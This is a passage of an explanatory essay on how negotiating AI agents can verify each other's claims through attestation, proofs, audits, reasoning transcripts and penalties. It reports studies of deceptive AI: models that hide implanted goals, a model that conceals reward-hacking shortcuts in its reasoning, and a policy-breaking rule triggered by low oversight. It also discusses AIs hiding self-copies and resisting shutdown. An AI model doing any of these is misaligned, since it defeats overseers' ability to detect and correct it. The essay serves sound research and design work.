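This fills a gap in program equilibrium, where an agent has to know that the code it has read is the code that will run. The report can cover more than the code. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system called Omega whose reports include fingerprints of the model, its data, the agent's policy, the user's request and the result. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a protocol called CrossGuard that lets environments on Intel and AMD processors attest to each other, so the two agents don't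 need the same brand of chip.

Attestation can also support a promise. Suppose only the attested program holds the key to the supplier's deposit, and its code pays the deposit to the manufacturer when a delivery is late. The supplier then can't take the money back, but it can still switch the machine off after the attestation, so the manufacturer needs another way to get the money, such as a second copy of the program elsewhere.

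ARIA considers secure hardware practical now, but considers its guarantees weaker than those of cryptography. It suggests using hardware when the stakes are low, and cryptography when the stakes are higher and either the computation is light or the parties can tolerate the overhead.

The hardware's guarantees are weaker because the receiver has to trust a physical device. Researchers have repeatedly recovered secrets from these environments by observing their timing, power use or memory traffic. Physical access makes an attack easier, and the supplier may own the machine and would profit from breaking into it. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence also depends on the implementation, an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints, and the chip maker's attestation service.

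Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, estimates that extracting a key from a TPM, a simpler device that stores a computer's keys, costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If the same were true of an attestation key, stealing one to cheat on a single $5,000 order would be a poor investment. But the thief could use the key to fake reports for many deals, until the chip maker found out and revoked it.

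### Models that prove their own answers

The manufacturer doesn't need to know which program produced an answer if it can check the answer itself. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to give an answer and then prove to a checking program that the answer is right. People write the checking program and must show that it almost never accepts a wrong answer, however capable or dishonest the model is.

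Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. As proof, it gives the numbers −1 and 3. The checking program confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side, and therefore 6. So no common divisor can be larger than 6, and the answer must be right. The two multipliers take some work to find but only a few simple calculations to check.

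The researchers used a model with 6.3 million parameters and numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that pass | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include the intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The first model is right 99.8% of the time, but a user doesn't know which answers are wrong. The last model gives a valid proof less often than a correct answer, but a user can be certain of every answer that has a valid proof. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's goals, so an agent can safely accept an answer with a valid proof from an adversary.

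Suppliers' agents could use this approach for claims such as "this delivery plan fits all your deadlines and needs only four trucks". The main limitation is that somebody has to define a correct answer and write a program that recognizes it. Nobody knows how to write such a program for the claim "we bargain in good faith". Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task.

### From bank records to green steel

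Claims about the physical world need evidence from outside the computer. In a blog post about CCTI, Kleppmann discusses the objection that cryptography can only prove relationships between numbers. The post gives the example of a steel company that says it uses hydrogen and electricity from renewable sources instead of coke, the coal-based fuel of a blast furnace. A sample of the steel may show which process the company used, but not how much carbon was emitted to make the hydrogen and electricity.

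The company can collect indirect evidence. It downloads its transactions from its bank and uses a tool such as TLSNotary to prove that they came from the bank's website. It links each payment to a digital invoice with data on the product and its emissions. The hydrogen and electricity suppliers provide similar proofs for what they sold. A zero-knowledge proof combines this evidence to show that the company bought plenty of green hydrogen and renewable electricity, and no coke, without revealing its accounts. Signed sensor readings, emails and certificates can add to the evidence.

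At each step, the steel's buyer still has to trust someone.

| Evidence | What the cryptography shows | What the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions | The bank's website listed these payments | The bank and its web certificate |
| Invoices | Each payment matches an invoice | The seller that wrote the invoice |
| Sensor readings | A device with a known key reported these values | The device, and whoever installed it |
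| Certificates | A certification body signed this statement | The body's inspectors |
| Combined proof | The evidence satisfies a fixed set of rules | The people who wrote the rules |

The hardest part is showing that something didn't happen. A list of payments that includes none for coke doesn't rule out a second bank account, a purchase by a sister company or coke left over from last year. Kleppmann notes that the company also has to prove it isn't reselling ordinary steel from another producer.

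Comparing quantities can help with this. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 50 kilograms of hydrogen, and the company claims to have made 100,000 tonnes. It should then have bought 5,000 tonnes of hydrogen. If it has invoices for only 3,000, at least 40,000 tonnes of the steel came from somewhere else or used another process. The rules also have to stop the company from selling the same tonne of green steel to two customers, which requires one shared record of everything it has sold.

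Kleppmann calls the result "compelling evidence", which seems right. A dishonest company would have to keep its coke purchases out of every record the proof covers, or find a bank, a hydrogen producer or an inspector willing to lie for it. That is possible, but much harder than falsely claiming on a website to be low-carbon.

Kleppmann and a doctoral student have already designed a simpler version for datacenters, in which the operator proves to each customer how much carbon the customer's computing emitted. Their design counted only emissions from electricity, not from manufacturing the hardware.

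### Will proofs lead to more deals?

CCTI wants to extend this work to the other claims a supplier might make. Cambridge's partners in the centre are the nonprofit SINE Foundation, the research lab Ink & Switch and the startup Light Squares. The initial grant is £2.4 million.

The money comes from Scaling Trust, which has nearly £50 million for work on secure coordination between agents. ARIA divides the work into open-source tools, basic research and a competition called the Arena, where teams will try to break one another's systems. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the first teams include one that embeds watermarks in robots' movements, one that provides data from automated manufacturing and one that studies self-proving models.

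CCTI's central hypothesis, still untested, is that agents with cryptographic proofs will reach agreements that people, or agents without such proofs, would not. The centre plans to build prototypes with language models and measure how much the proofs help. It is also developing ways for agents to decide which further evidence is worth obtaining.

The hypothesis could fail even if the cryptography works. In Bottazzi and Park's experiment, models responded more to the claim that they were in a protected environment than to the evidence for it. Customers in Erlei and Meub's market didn't reliably benefit from being able to verify their treatment. A useful test would therefore compare agents that receive valid proofs with agents that receive the same claims without proof, and include some senders that lie.

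ARIA argues that researchers can work on coordination separately from alignment, and make progress even with "misaligned" agents. This is plausible for claims about steel, because the evidence is equally good whatever the agent presenting it wants, but less plausible for claims about what an agent will do in a situation nobody foresaw.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

All these tools assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers. Both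 companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

Outsiders have tried to identify the algorithms from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published three days earlier. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The advisory tells organizations to look for these curves but still allows larger ones and the older RSA method. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less sure, because the agency already recommended larger curves and long RSA keys before the discovery.

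Garrett points to further evidence for Valsorda's reading. Experts used to rate the 256-bit curve P-256 as stronger than RSA with 2,048-bit keys (RSA-2048). Yet the NSA accepts RSA-2048 in some older systems, and Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain important certificates that use P-256 but keep trusting those that use RSA-2048. Valsorda's reading therefore seems more likely, but nobody has confirmed it publicly, and the cost of an attack is unknown.

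If it is right, someone with enough resources could forge the signature of a laboratory, a bank or a sensor. Attestation reports are also signatures, so a supplier could forge one to "prove" that it ran a program it never ran. Many devices have built-in keys and are hard to upgrade. Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256.

The risk for zero-knowledge proofs depends on their design. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes pairing-based cryptography, which zkLLM uses to keep its proofs to 183 kilobytes. FlashProve and Sable instead rely on hash functions, which aren't on the list, but their proofs are larger, at about 19 and 141 megabytes respectively. Even a sound proof about a signed test log is worthless if someone forged its signature.

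The remedy for signatures is to switch to the post-quantum standard ML-DSA. A separate result from Anthropic gives a speedup on the kind of mathematics behind that standard, but Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) explains that the speedup appears only for much larger problems than the standard uses. The switch protects a receiver only once it is complete, because a forger can use the old type of signature as long as the manufacturer's agent still accepts it. Old records are also at risk, because a forger can put any date on a document. A laboratory can protect its existing logs by signing them again with the new method.

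### The agreed program may still be dishonest

Suppose the cryptography is sound, the hardware is secure, and the manufacturer's agent receives a valid report that the supplier's agent runs Qwen3-32B. The manufacturer then knows which model it is dealing with but not what instructions the model was given. Instructions had a decisive effect in Erlei and Meub's market.

The supplier may not want to reveal its prompt, which contains the lowest price it would accept. It could instead publish a template, such as "Negotiate honestly and don't accept less than ___", and prove that its prompt is this template with a number in the blank. The manufacturer then learns the instructions but not the price. The proof has to cover everything the model reads, or the supplier could use a second message to tell the model to ignore the first.

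Even this doesn't show that the model will follow the instruction to be honest, because nobody can fully predict a language model's behavior from its weights. The supplier may also give false information to a model that negotiates honestly, or run a second, unattested agent that misleads the manufacturer about something else.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. Attestation can reveal the change if the manufacturer knows the fingerprint of the proper model, but it can't reveal a fault that the proper model already had.

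Two extensions get closer to proving how the agent behaves. In the first, a supplier runs a standard test inside a trusted execution environment, which attests to the score. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) mentions work that does this for accuracy, fairness and safety. The manufacturer can then be sure the model earned its score, but a model that recognizes the test may behave differently in a negotiation.

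The other extension attests to what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, which attests whether the observed actions of an AI agent on a supercomputer satisfy constraints derived from the job it was authorized to do. A similar system could confirm that the supplier's agent never contacted a rival bidder or opened a file it had no right to see. It would cover only the actions it observes and the rules written for it. To predict what the agent will do beyond those rules, the manufacturer would have to learn something about the agent's goals from its weights, training or design.

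## Can an AI's design let others check its goals?

An AI's goals must come from its program, its weights and its instructions, and others could in principle inspect all three. Some researchers therefore expect AIs to trust one another more easily than people do. Their argument is mostly about AIs with clearly defined objectives, which today's language models don't have.

### Building a joint successor

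Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post, starts from a choice that companies face. Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that secrecy will cost them some deals. A merger avoids some of these costs, but the merged company has to keep supervising managers and staff who have goals of their own. Dai argues that AIs could merge without this lasting cost by building a new AI that has the agreed goal from the start:

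1. The two AIs bargain over the design of the new AI, including a goal that is a compromise between theirs.
2. They build it together in a place where both can watch.
3. Each checks that the result matches the design.
4. Each hands over its resources and shuts down.

Two AIs can build a successor together without either having to prove what its own code is. Dai thinks it is much easier to check a new AI during construction than to find out what code an existing one is running. Even a dishonest AI can help build an honest successor, and its own goals hardly matter once it has given up its resources.

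In 2009, Dai conjectured that joint construction allows exactly the same cooperation as letting programs read each other's source code. A simple model supports this. In this model, each firm names a plan for both firms and a fallback for itself. If they name the same plan, a joint machine carries it out. Otherwise, each firm plays its fallback.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both firms can name the plan "both cooperate" with the fallback "defect". Each then gets 3, and a firm that names a different plan gets at most 1. The same method works for any feasible outcome that gives each firm more than it can guarantee itself, because each firm's fallback can limit the other to that guaranteed amount. Tennenholtz's theorem gives the same set of outcomes for programs that read each other.

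The two methods differ slightly when the firms need a random choice, for example to decide who gets an exclusive license. A joint machine can toss a coin for both. Separate programs can each pick 0 or 1, with the license going to the supplier if the sum is even. Either firm can guarantee a fair result by picking at random, as long as the other firm can't see its number before choosing.

So merging doesn't produce better outcomes than reading each other's code, and the AIs still have to bargain over which outcome they want. The advantage of merging is that they have to check a new system they built together instead of checking each other.

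### What would the successor want?

Dai assumes that each AI has a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and that the successor maximizes a weighted average of the two scores. This is less straightforward than it sounds. Suppose the successor has 100 hours of machine time to divide. The supplier's AI scores an outcome by the hours *x* that the supplier gets, and the manufacturer's AI by the remaining 100 − x. If the supplier's score has weight *w*, the successor maximizes

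wx + (1 − w)(100 − x)

With a weight of exactly 0.5, every division is equally good, but with 0.51 the best choice is to give the supplier all 100 hours. The AIs could instead agree to pick the weight by lottery, so that each has a fair chance of getting everything. They need a lottery less if extra hours are worth less to a firm that already has many.

The AIs may also disagree about the facts. Suppose they plan to split a profit of 100 equally, but the supplier's AI thinks that demand has an 80% chance of rising and the manufacturer's AI thinks it has a 20% chance. Both would prefer a successor that gives 90 to whichever firm turns out to be right, because each then expects

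0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74

instead of 50. Dai suggested that the successor should average the two AIs' beliefs as well as their goals, but these two AIs would rather bet against each other.

### Would a merger work?

An AI can't put its objective into a successor if nobody can separate that objective from the rest of the system. In a language model, whatever makes it prefer one outcome to another may be spread across billions of weights and mixed with its knowledge of the world. In a 2019 discussion, Dai replied that the AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that score outcomes, then train the successor on a weighted average of the scores, without needing a formula. Dai expected AIs that could do this to outcompete any that couldn't, because they could merge and coordinate better.

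Whether they would depends on how much output a separable design gives up. Suppose AIs lose 15% of their output to disputes and failed deals, and that merging would save all of it. A separable AI that produces 10% less would then be ahead, with 90 units of output against 85, but one that produces 20% less would be behind, with 80. Nobody knows the real figures. The first separable AIs would also have few others to merge with, so they might lose before they could benefit from merging.

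The successor might be hard to check even if both AIs can read its source code. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* cites a warning by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run. A compromised compiler can add a backdoor to a particular program, and can add the code that does this to every new version of itself, while the source code of both programs looks clean. So the two AIs have to check their tools as well as the successor's design. If the successor is a neural network, they could watch every step of its training and still not know what goals it had learned.

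Neither the manufacturer's AI nor the supplier's will want to hand over its resources first. They can solve this by programming the successor so that if only one of them hands over its resources, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have acted. The AI that goes first then loses little if the other backs out. But some resources are hard to transfer, such as a permit or a contract that needs a third party's consent.

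Today's agents also don't own the resources they bargain over, so the supplier's agent can't give away the factory. The two firms could do something more limited, such as jointly designing an agent to carry out a single deal, much like the mediator in Ng and Shen's market.

The hardest condition to verify is that neither AI has kept anything back. Before the merger, the supplier's AI could copy itself to a rented server and hide some money. Proof that one machine runs the agreed program doesn't rule out a copy on another. If the supplier has 100 computers and the agreed program needs 70, the manufacturer could keep the other 30 busy by demanding answers to hard puzzles. But if the supplier really has 120 computers, or knows a faster way to solve the puzzles, it could still run a hidden copy.

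A little cheating may not matter, because a copy with one server can't easily compete with a successor that controls two companies. Cheating matters more if the copy can do a lot of damage with few resources, for example because it kept the password to the manufacturer's bank account.

Dai concluded in 2019 that if AIs can merge, they won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people can't count on such laws to protect human property. Dai also concluded that an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put the safer AI at a disadvantage.

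Other features of AIs make coordination harder. A program can break an agreement, copy itself to another country and return under a new name, which is difficult for a person with only one body. AIs may also have stranger and more varied goals than people, which makes them harder to predict. Current AIs can't merge in Dai's sense, but the ability to coordinate will probably grow gradually, so both sides of this debate could be right at different times.

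### What can others learn from the weights?

A supplier could give the manufacturer every weight of the model behind its agent, but the weights alone don't describe the agent's goals. *Interpretability* researchers try to provide such a description.

In simple settings, researchers can already read something like a goal from an agent's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied an agent that had to reach a target square on a grid with obstacles. The researchers trained probes, small programs that predict a fact from the network's internal activity, to test how the agent represented its distance from the target and its planned moves. Before the agent reasoned, its activity contained broader spatial information and longer plans. Afterward, it was more focused on the next move. But these researchers knew what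 the goal was and where to look, while the manufacturer has no list of the secret goals a supplier's agent might have.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help when a model doesn't explain itself truthfully. They trained 720 versions of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one illustration, a model breaks a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models were trained to explain their rule truthfully, some were trained to give a completely different rule, and some weren't trained to explain anything. Another AI saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and tried to work out the rule to predict further decisions.

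When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave false explanations or none, the best tools, which measured how strongly each input affected the decision, raised accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Several better-known methods, which try to identify concepts or trace circuits inside the network, gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also proved that a tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(I/2), where *I* measures how much the tool reveals about the model's decisions beyond what the model's past behavior and explanations reveal. Access to the network therefore doesn't improve the best possible accuracy if it only repeats what the manufacturer could have learned by asking. The rules in this experiment involved at most four of ten labeled inputs, so a real agent's goals should be much harder to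 find.

### Audits for hidden goals

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more realistic task. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

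The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a second AI wrote a variety of opening passages, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that instead examined or changed the model's internal activity did less well, and one meant to push models toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

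Suppose that 20 of 100 suppliers' agents are secretly disloyal, and that an audit catches 58% of them and never accuses an innocent one. All 80 innocent agents pass, along with about eight disloyal ones, so an agent that passes has about a 10% chance of being disloyal, down from 20% before the audit. That reduction is useful for a small order but not enough to justify giving an agent control of the company's bank account.

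The assumption about innocent agents is optimistic. Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior and the investigator always made ten guesses, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the investigator would accuse an innocent model.

The results also depended on how the researchers had implanted the behavior. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time against models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped much less against models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A dishonest supplier would choose the method that made the behavior hardest to detect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools that help find implanted behaviors may not help find naturally occurring ones, so it is uncertain whether these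 results apply to goals that nobody implanted on purpose.

Auditors can also put an agent in a situation where it would gain from behaving badly and see what it does. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran such simulations on models from six developers, including its own, specifically to look for serious misbehavior. Such a test can show that an agent is willing to do harm, but a good result covers only the situations the testers thought of, and it is weaker evidence if the agent knew it was being tested.

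Developers face this problem when they vouch for their own models. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models lacked consistent dangerous goals, citing evidence that included an audit, monitoring and trials on deliberately flawed models. It also had to discuss whether deception could have significantly distorted this evidence. A supplier's customers would have to ask the same question with less access and time.

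### Does written reasoning reveal goals?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The supplier could let the manufacturer read this text, perhaps inside a protected environment that keeps the supplier's lowest acceptable price private. If the supplier's agent had written "the parts are faulty, but the buyer won't notice", the manufacturer could detect the deception without an interpretability tool.

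Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that models don't always write down what drove their answers. Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google checked how often the model took shortcuts that earn a good score without properly solving the task, and whether its reasoning mentioned them.

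According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, going by those signs, 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number hidden would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the model's reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

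This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. There is some evidence that the pressure on the reasoning was the cause. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant.

Customers could create the same pressure without meaning to. If manufacturers turn down agents whose reasoning looks dishonest, suppliers have an incentive to train agents whose reasoning looks honest, which may be easier than making them honest. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence if the supplier can show that nobody trained the model on how its reasoning looks. The manufacturer would need a trustworthy record of the training as well as the reasoning.

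### Shared origin and trained honesty

Suppose the supplier and the manufacturer use the same model, and attestation confirms it. The manufacturer can then study its own copy for as long as it likes, instead of relying on a short audit of the supplier's agent. It can also learn from other firms' experience with the model.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* suggests that most of the safety-relevant traits in Gemini models come from the initial training on text and from fine-tuning on examples of good answers, rather than from later training by trial and error. Google DeepMind doesn't claim this holds for other models. Where it does, two agents that share these early stages may have similar dispositions even if their later training differs.

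Similar agents might also cooperate because each expects the other to reason the same way. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability *q* that the other will make the same choice it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, its expected payoff is 3*q* if it cooperates and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) if it defects, so cooperation looks better if *q* is more than 5/7, or about 71%. This reasoning is controversial because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the other does.

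In Erlei and Meub's market, GPT-5.1 played both the sellers and the customers, yet the sellers still planned to cheat the customers. Two copies of a model can have opposite goals if their principals give them opposite instructions.

A model would avoid this problem if it stayed honest no matter what instructions it received. Honesty is also an especially useful trait to verify, because the manufacturer could then ask the agent about all its other goals. Developers that serve many principals have some reason to provide such a model.

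But others can undo the developer's work. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted a behavior in models using just 6,000 conversations. Half were ordinary conversations that kept the rest of the models' behavior normal. Further training taught the models to hide the implanted behavior. A supplier could do the same to any model whose weights it can download. The manufacturer should therefore ask for proof that the agent runs the developer's original weights, and should trust audits of those weights more than audits of the supplier's own version. The original weights could still contain flaws that the developer missed.

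### Agents that change their own goals

Dai also considered AIs that can modify themselves but can't merge. They could all adopt the same compromise goal, which would work as well as a merger if they could verify and enforce the change.

A much smaller change can be enough. Suppose the supplier's and manufacturer's agents each modify themselves so that betraying a cooperative partner lowers their own payoff by 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, betrayal then gives them 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 they get by cooperating. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, although mutual defection remains one.

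Both agents have to make the change. If only the supplier's agent does, the manufacturer's agent still gains by defecting, so neither should change unless it can see that the other has changed too. Dai suggests that a trusted third party could supervise, but points out that this might stop working once only two large groups are left, since no outsider would remain.

An agent that can change its goals may also be able to change them back. The manufacturer needs to know that the new goal will last at least as long as the deal, for example because the agent has given up access to its own weights. The supplier must also be unable to restore an old copy of the agent.

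Language models can't yet edit a goal as neatly as this example assumes. A firm can change its agent's instructions in seconds, but it can change them back just as fast. The effects of further training last longer, but someone then has to check what the model learned, which raises the same difficulties as auditing.

### When others control what an agent sees

An agent can only evaluate the evidence that reaches it. The manufacturer's agent may use a program to check a signature, but it sees only the answer that the manufacturer's computers return. The manufacturer could therefore convince its agent of something false, such as that a rival has offered the same parts for 70, and an honest agent would repeat it sincerely. Even a perfect check of the agent's goals wouldn't reveal this lie, so the supplier also has to ask where the agent got its information.

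Developers have even more control, because they choose what a model learns in training as well as what it sees afterward. This makes it hard for them to convince their own models of anything. They regularly invent situations to test how models behave, so a model that receives an offer from its developer has good reason to suspect a test. If it sees 1,000 fake offers for every genuine one, it should give a typical offer about a 0.1% chance of being real.

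*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes that a developer reserve a pair of special markers and promise never to put an intentional falsehood between them. The developer would use the markers rarely, when a model might otherwise doubt an important statement. Forethought wants developers to be able to make deals with AIs that turn out to have goals of their own.

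The policy has to stop other people from using the markers to lie. Only designated administrators could use them, and the developer would filter them out of everyone else's messages. The developer would also log each use, and a compliance officer would review the logs and publish a report every quarter. If the markers appeared on 20 genuine offers and one forged one, a model could give a marked offer about a 95% chance of being genuine.

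Forethought allows two exceptions. Early training text may include false statements between the markers, since it will contain discussions of the policy. And if a model has to withstand any possible input and the developer can't filter out the markers, the developer may test the model with marked falsehoods, but only after training it not to rely on the markers.

In tests without the markers, a developer could also make a model believe that it belongs to another company with a different honesty policy, then lie to it under that policy. The draft therefore bans deceptive offers of cooperation to models that don't know or are confused about the real policy, except in some tests of whether a model can withstand any input. Under the draft, the developer also intends to compensate AIs for harm they suffer by helping it, especially if someone deceived them. It would keep the weights of deployed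 models, and records of tests that involved deception, so that it could do this later.

The model still has to believe that the policy exists. Forethought suggests including internal messages, code and records about the policy in the training data, without removing examples of violations. But the developer could fake these too, and a report from an outside inspector would also reach the model through the developer. Forethought thinks advanced models might be able to tell real online discussions from invented ones, or might think a company is unlikely to go to the trouble of faking them.

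That is plausible for a large fabrication, which would have to fit with the rest of the model's information about the world. A developer can't falsify too much of that information without making the model less useful. The claim is less convincing for a small lie, such as leaving one violation out of the records.

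## Who enforces honest claims, and what do current agent protocols check?

The manufacturer doesn't have to inspect the supplier's agent if it knows that the supplier would lose more by lying than it could gain. For this to work, somebody has to detect lies, know whom to charge and be able to collect the penalty.

### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a lie gains the supplier 100 and the manufacturer detects one such lie in ten. If the supplier only has to give back the gain when the manufacturer catches it, lying still earns it 90 on average. An added penalty *P* deters the lie only if

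0.1 × P ≥ 0.9 × 100

The penalty must therefore be at least 900. For a gain *G* and a chance of detection *p*, the smallest penalty that works is

P = G(1 − p)/p

| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters a lie worth 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |

The supplier may not have 900 to lose. If it can lose at most 500, the threat deters lying only if the manufacturer detects at least one lie in six.

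Large penalties also hurt honest suppliers if the manufacturer makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly accuses one honest supplier in a hundred. The penalty then has to be 1,000, because a supplier can no longer be sure of avoiding it by being honest. This costs an honest supplier 10 per deal on average, so one that expects to earn only 8 from the deal will stay away.

### Losing future business

A firm can also punish a partner by cooperating less in later deals, which doesn't require a court or a deposit. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both firms cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever.

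Let the *discount factor* δ be the value today of getting 1 in the next deal. It is below 1 because the next deal comes later and may never happen. A firm that always cooperates gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A firm that defects now gets

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good if δ is at least 1/2. If the firms discount future deals only because the relationship may end, this means they must expect at least two deals on average, counting the current one.

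Milder retaliation deters defection only if firms are more patient. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, notes that tit for tat prevailed over defection in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of computer programs. But a firm facing tit for tat can defect once, get 0 in the next round by cooperating while the other firm retaliates, and then return to 3. This is unprofitable only if δ is at least 2/3.

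The firms must also notice defections. Suppose the manufacturer notices with probability *p* and then retaliates forever. By defecting once, the supplier gains 2 now and risks losing 2 in every later deal, so cooperation requires

δ ≥ 1/(1 + p)

If the manufacturer notices only one defection in ten, δ must be at least 10/11, so the firms must expect at least 11 deals. If both know which deal will be the last, the threat fails. Each will defect in the last deal whatever happened before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal.

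### Agents that can disappear

Retaliation works only if the manufacturer can recognize a supplier that cheated it. If identities are free, the supplier can take its 5 and return under a new name. This seems easy for AI agents. According to Reid and colleagues' August 2026 report for the Australian government, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

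The manufacturer could put all newcomers on probation. Suppose both firms defect in a newcomer's first two deals, earning 1 each per deal, and cooperate after that. A supplier that cheats and returns under a new name gains 2 now but loses 2 in each of the next two deals. Probation deters this if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. One deal on probation would never be enough, because a later loss of 2 is worth less than an immediate gain of 2. Honest newcomers have to go through probation too, a drawback of easily replaced identities that Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick described in 2001.

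A refundable deposit is often cheaper for honest suppliers. At 6% interest a year, tying up 900 for a month costs 4.50. The deposit also works when the firms will never deal again. But someone has to decide when the supplier loses the deposit, and the same deposit must not cover too many deals at once.

Agents can easily make this last problem worse by copying themselves. Suppose ten copies of the supplier's agent each tell a lie worth 100, all backed by the same deposit of 900. The manufacturers still have a 10% chance of detecting each lie, so they have a 65% chance of detecting at least one. On average, the supplier loses 586 of its deposit but keeps 900 from the lies, so a deposit that deters one lie doesn't deter ten at once. The deposit has to grow with the number of open deals, and the manufacturers need to know that the copies belong to the same firm.

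A firm may also create an agent for a single negotiation and delete it afterward. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability don't deter agents with such transient identities. The firm usually outlasts the agent and cares about its money and future customers, so the threat of penalties should apply to the firm. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should go beyond a name or wallet address and link the agent to its operator, software version, permitted tasks and evidence of its past behavior.

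A firm that is liable only for lies it ordered has reason to tell its agent to "get the best price" and not check closely what the agent says. Making the firm liable for everything its agent says gives it reason to choose an honest agent and check its work, though it will also pay for some mistakes it couldn't have prevented. Neither rule helps if the firm is a shell company with no assets, so the manufacturer may still want a deposit or an insurer's guarantee.

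### Who can collect?

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. If one organization runs all the agents, it can change or stop any of them. If several organizations use a shared platform, its terms can set standards of conduct, name an arbitrator, define what counts as evidence and let either side cancel a large deal within a fixed period. The platform can also suspend agents automatically, but disputes are still resolved at human speed.

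On the open internet, nobody has the authority to enforce honest claims across all agents. Reid and colleagues therefore advise firms to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile and to limit how much they could lose to it.

A program that holds the supplier's deposit can partly replace an arbitrator when a delivery is late. But it can't measure a brake disc, so checking a claim about quality still requires a report from somebody both firms trust.

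### Proof, stake, reputation and constraint

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six ways agent protocols can create trust. An agent can start by describing itself or by showing a credential that someone else signed. The other four ways more directly affect whether a supplier would benefit from dishonesty.

| Source of trust | Effect on a dishonest supplier | How it can fail |
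|---|---|---|
| Proof | Makes a false claim more likely to fail | The rules don't cover the important fact, or the supplier proves only what looks good |
| Stake | Adds a penalty | Nobody detects the lie, the gain exceeds the stake, or the judges collude |
| Reputation | Puts future business at risk | The supplier buys fake reviews, changes its name, or behaves well until a large deal |
| Constraint | Limits what a lie can gain | The agent escapes its limits or does harm within them |

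These sources can support one another. Deterring the supplier required a penalty of 900 when a lie gained 100 and the manufacturer detected one lie in ten. If the manufacturer halves the order, so that a lie gains only 50, and better evidence doubles the chance of detection, a penalty of 200 is enough.

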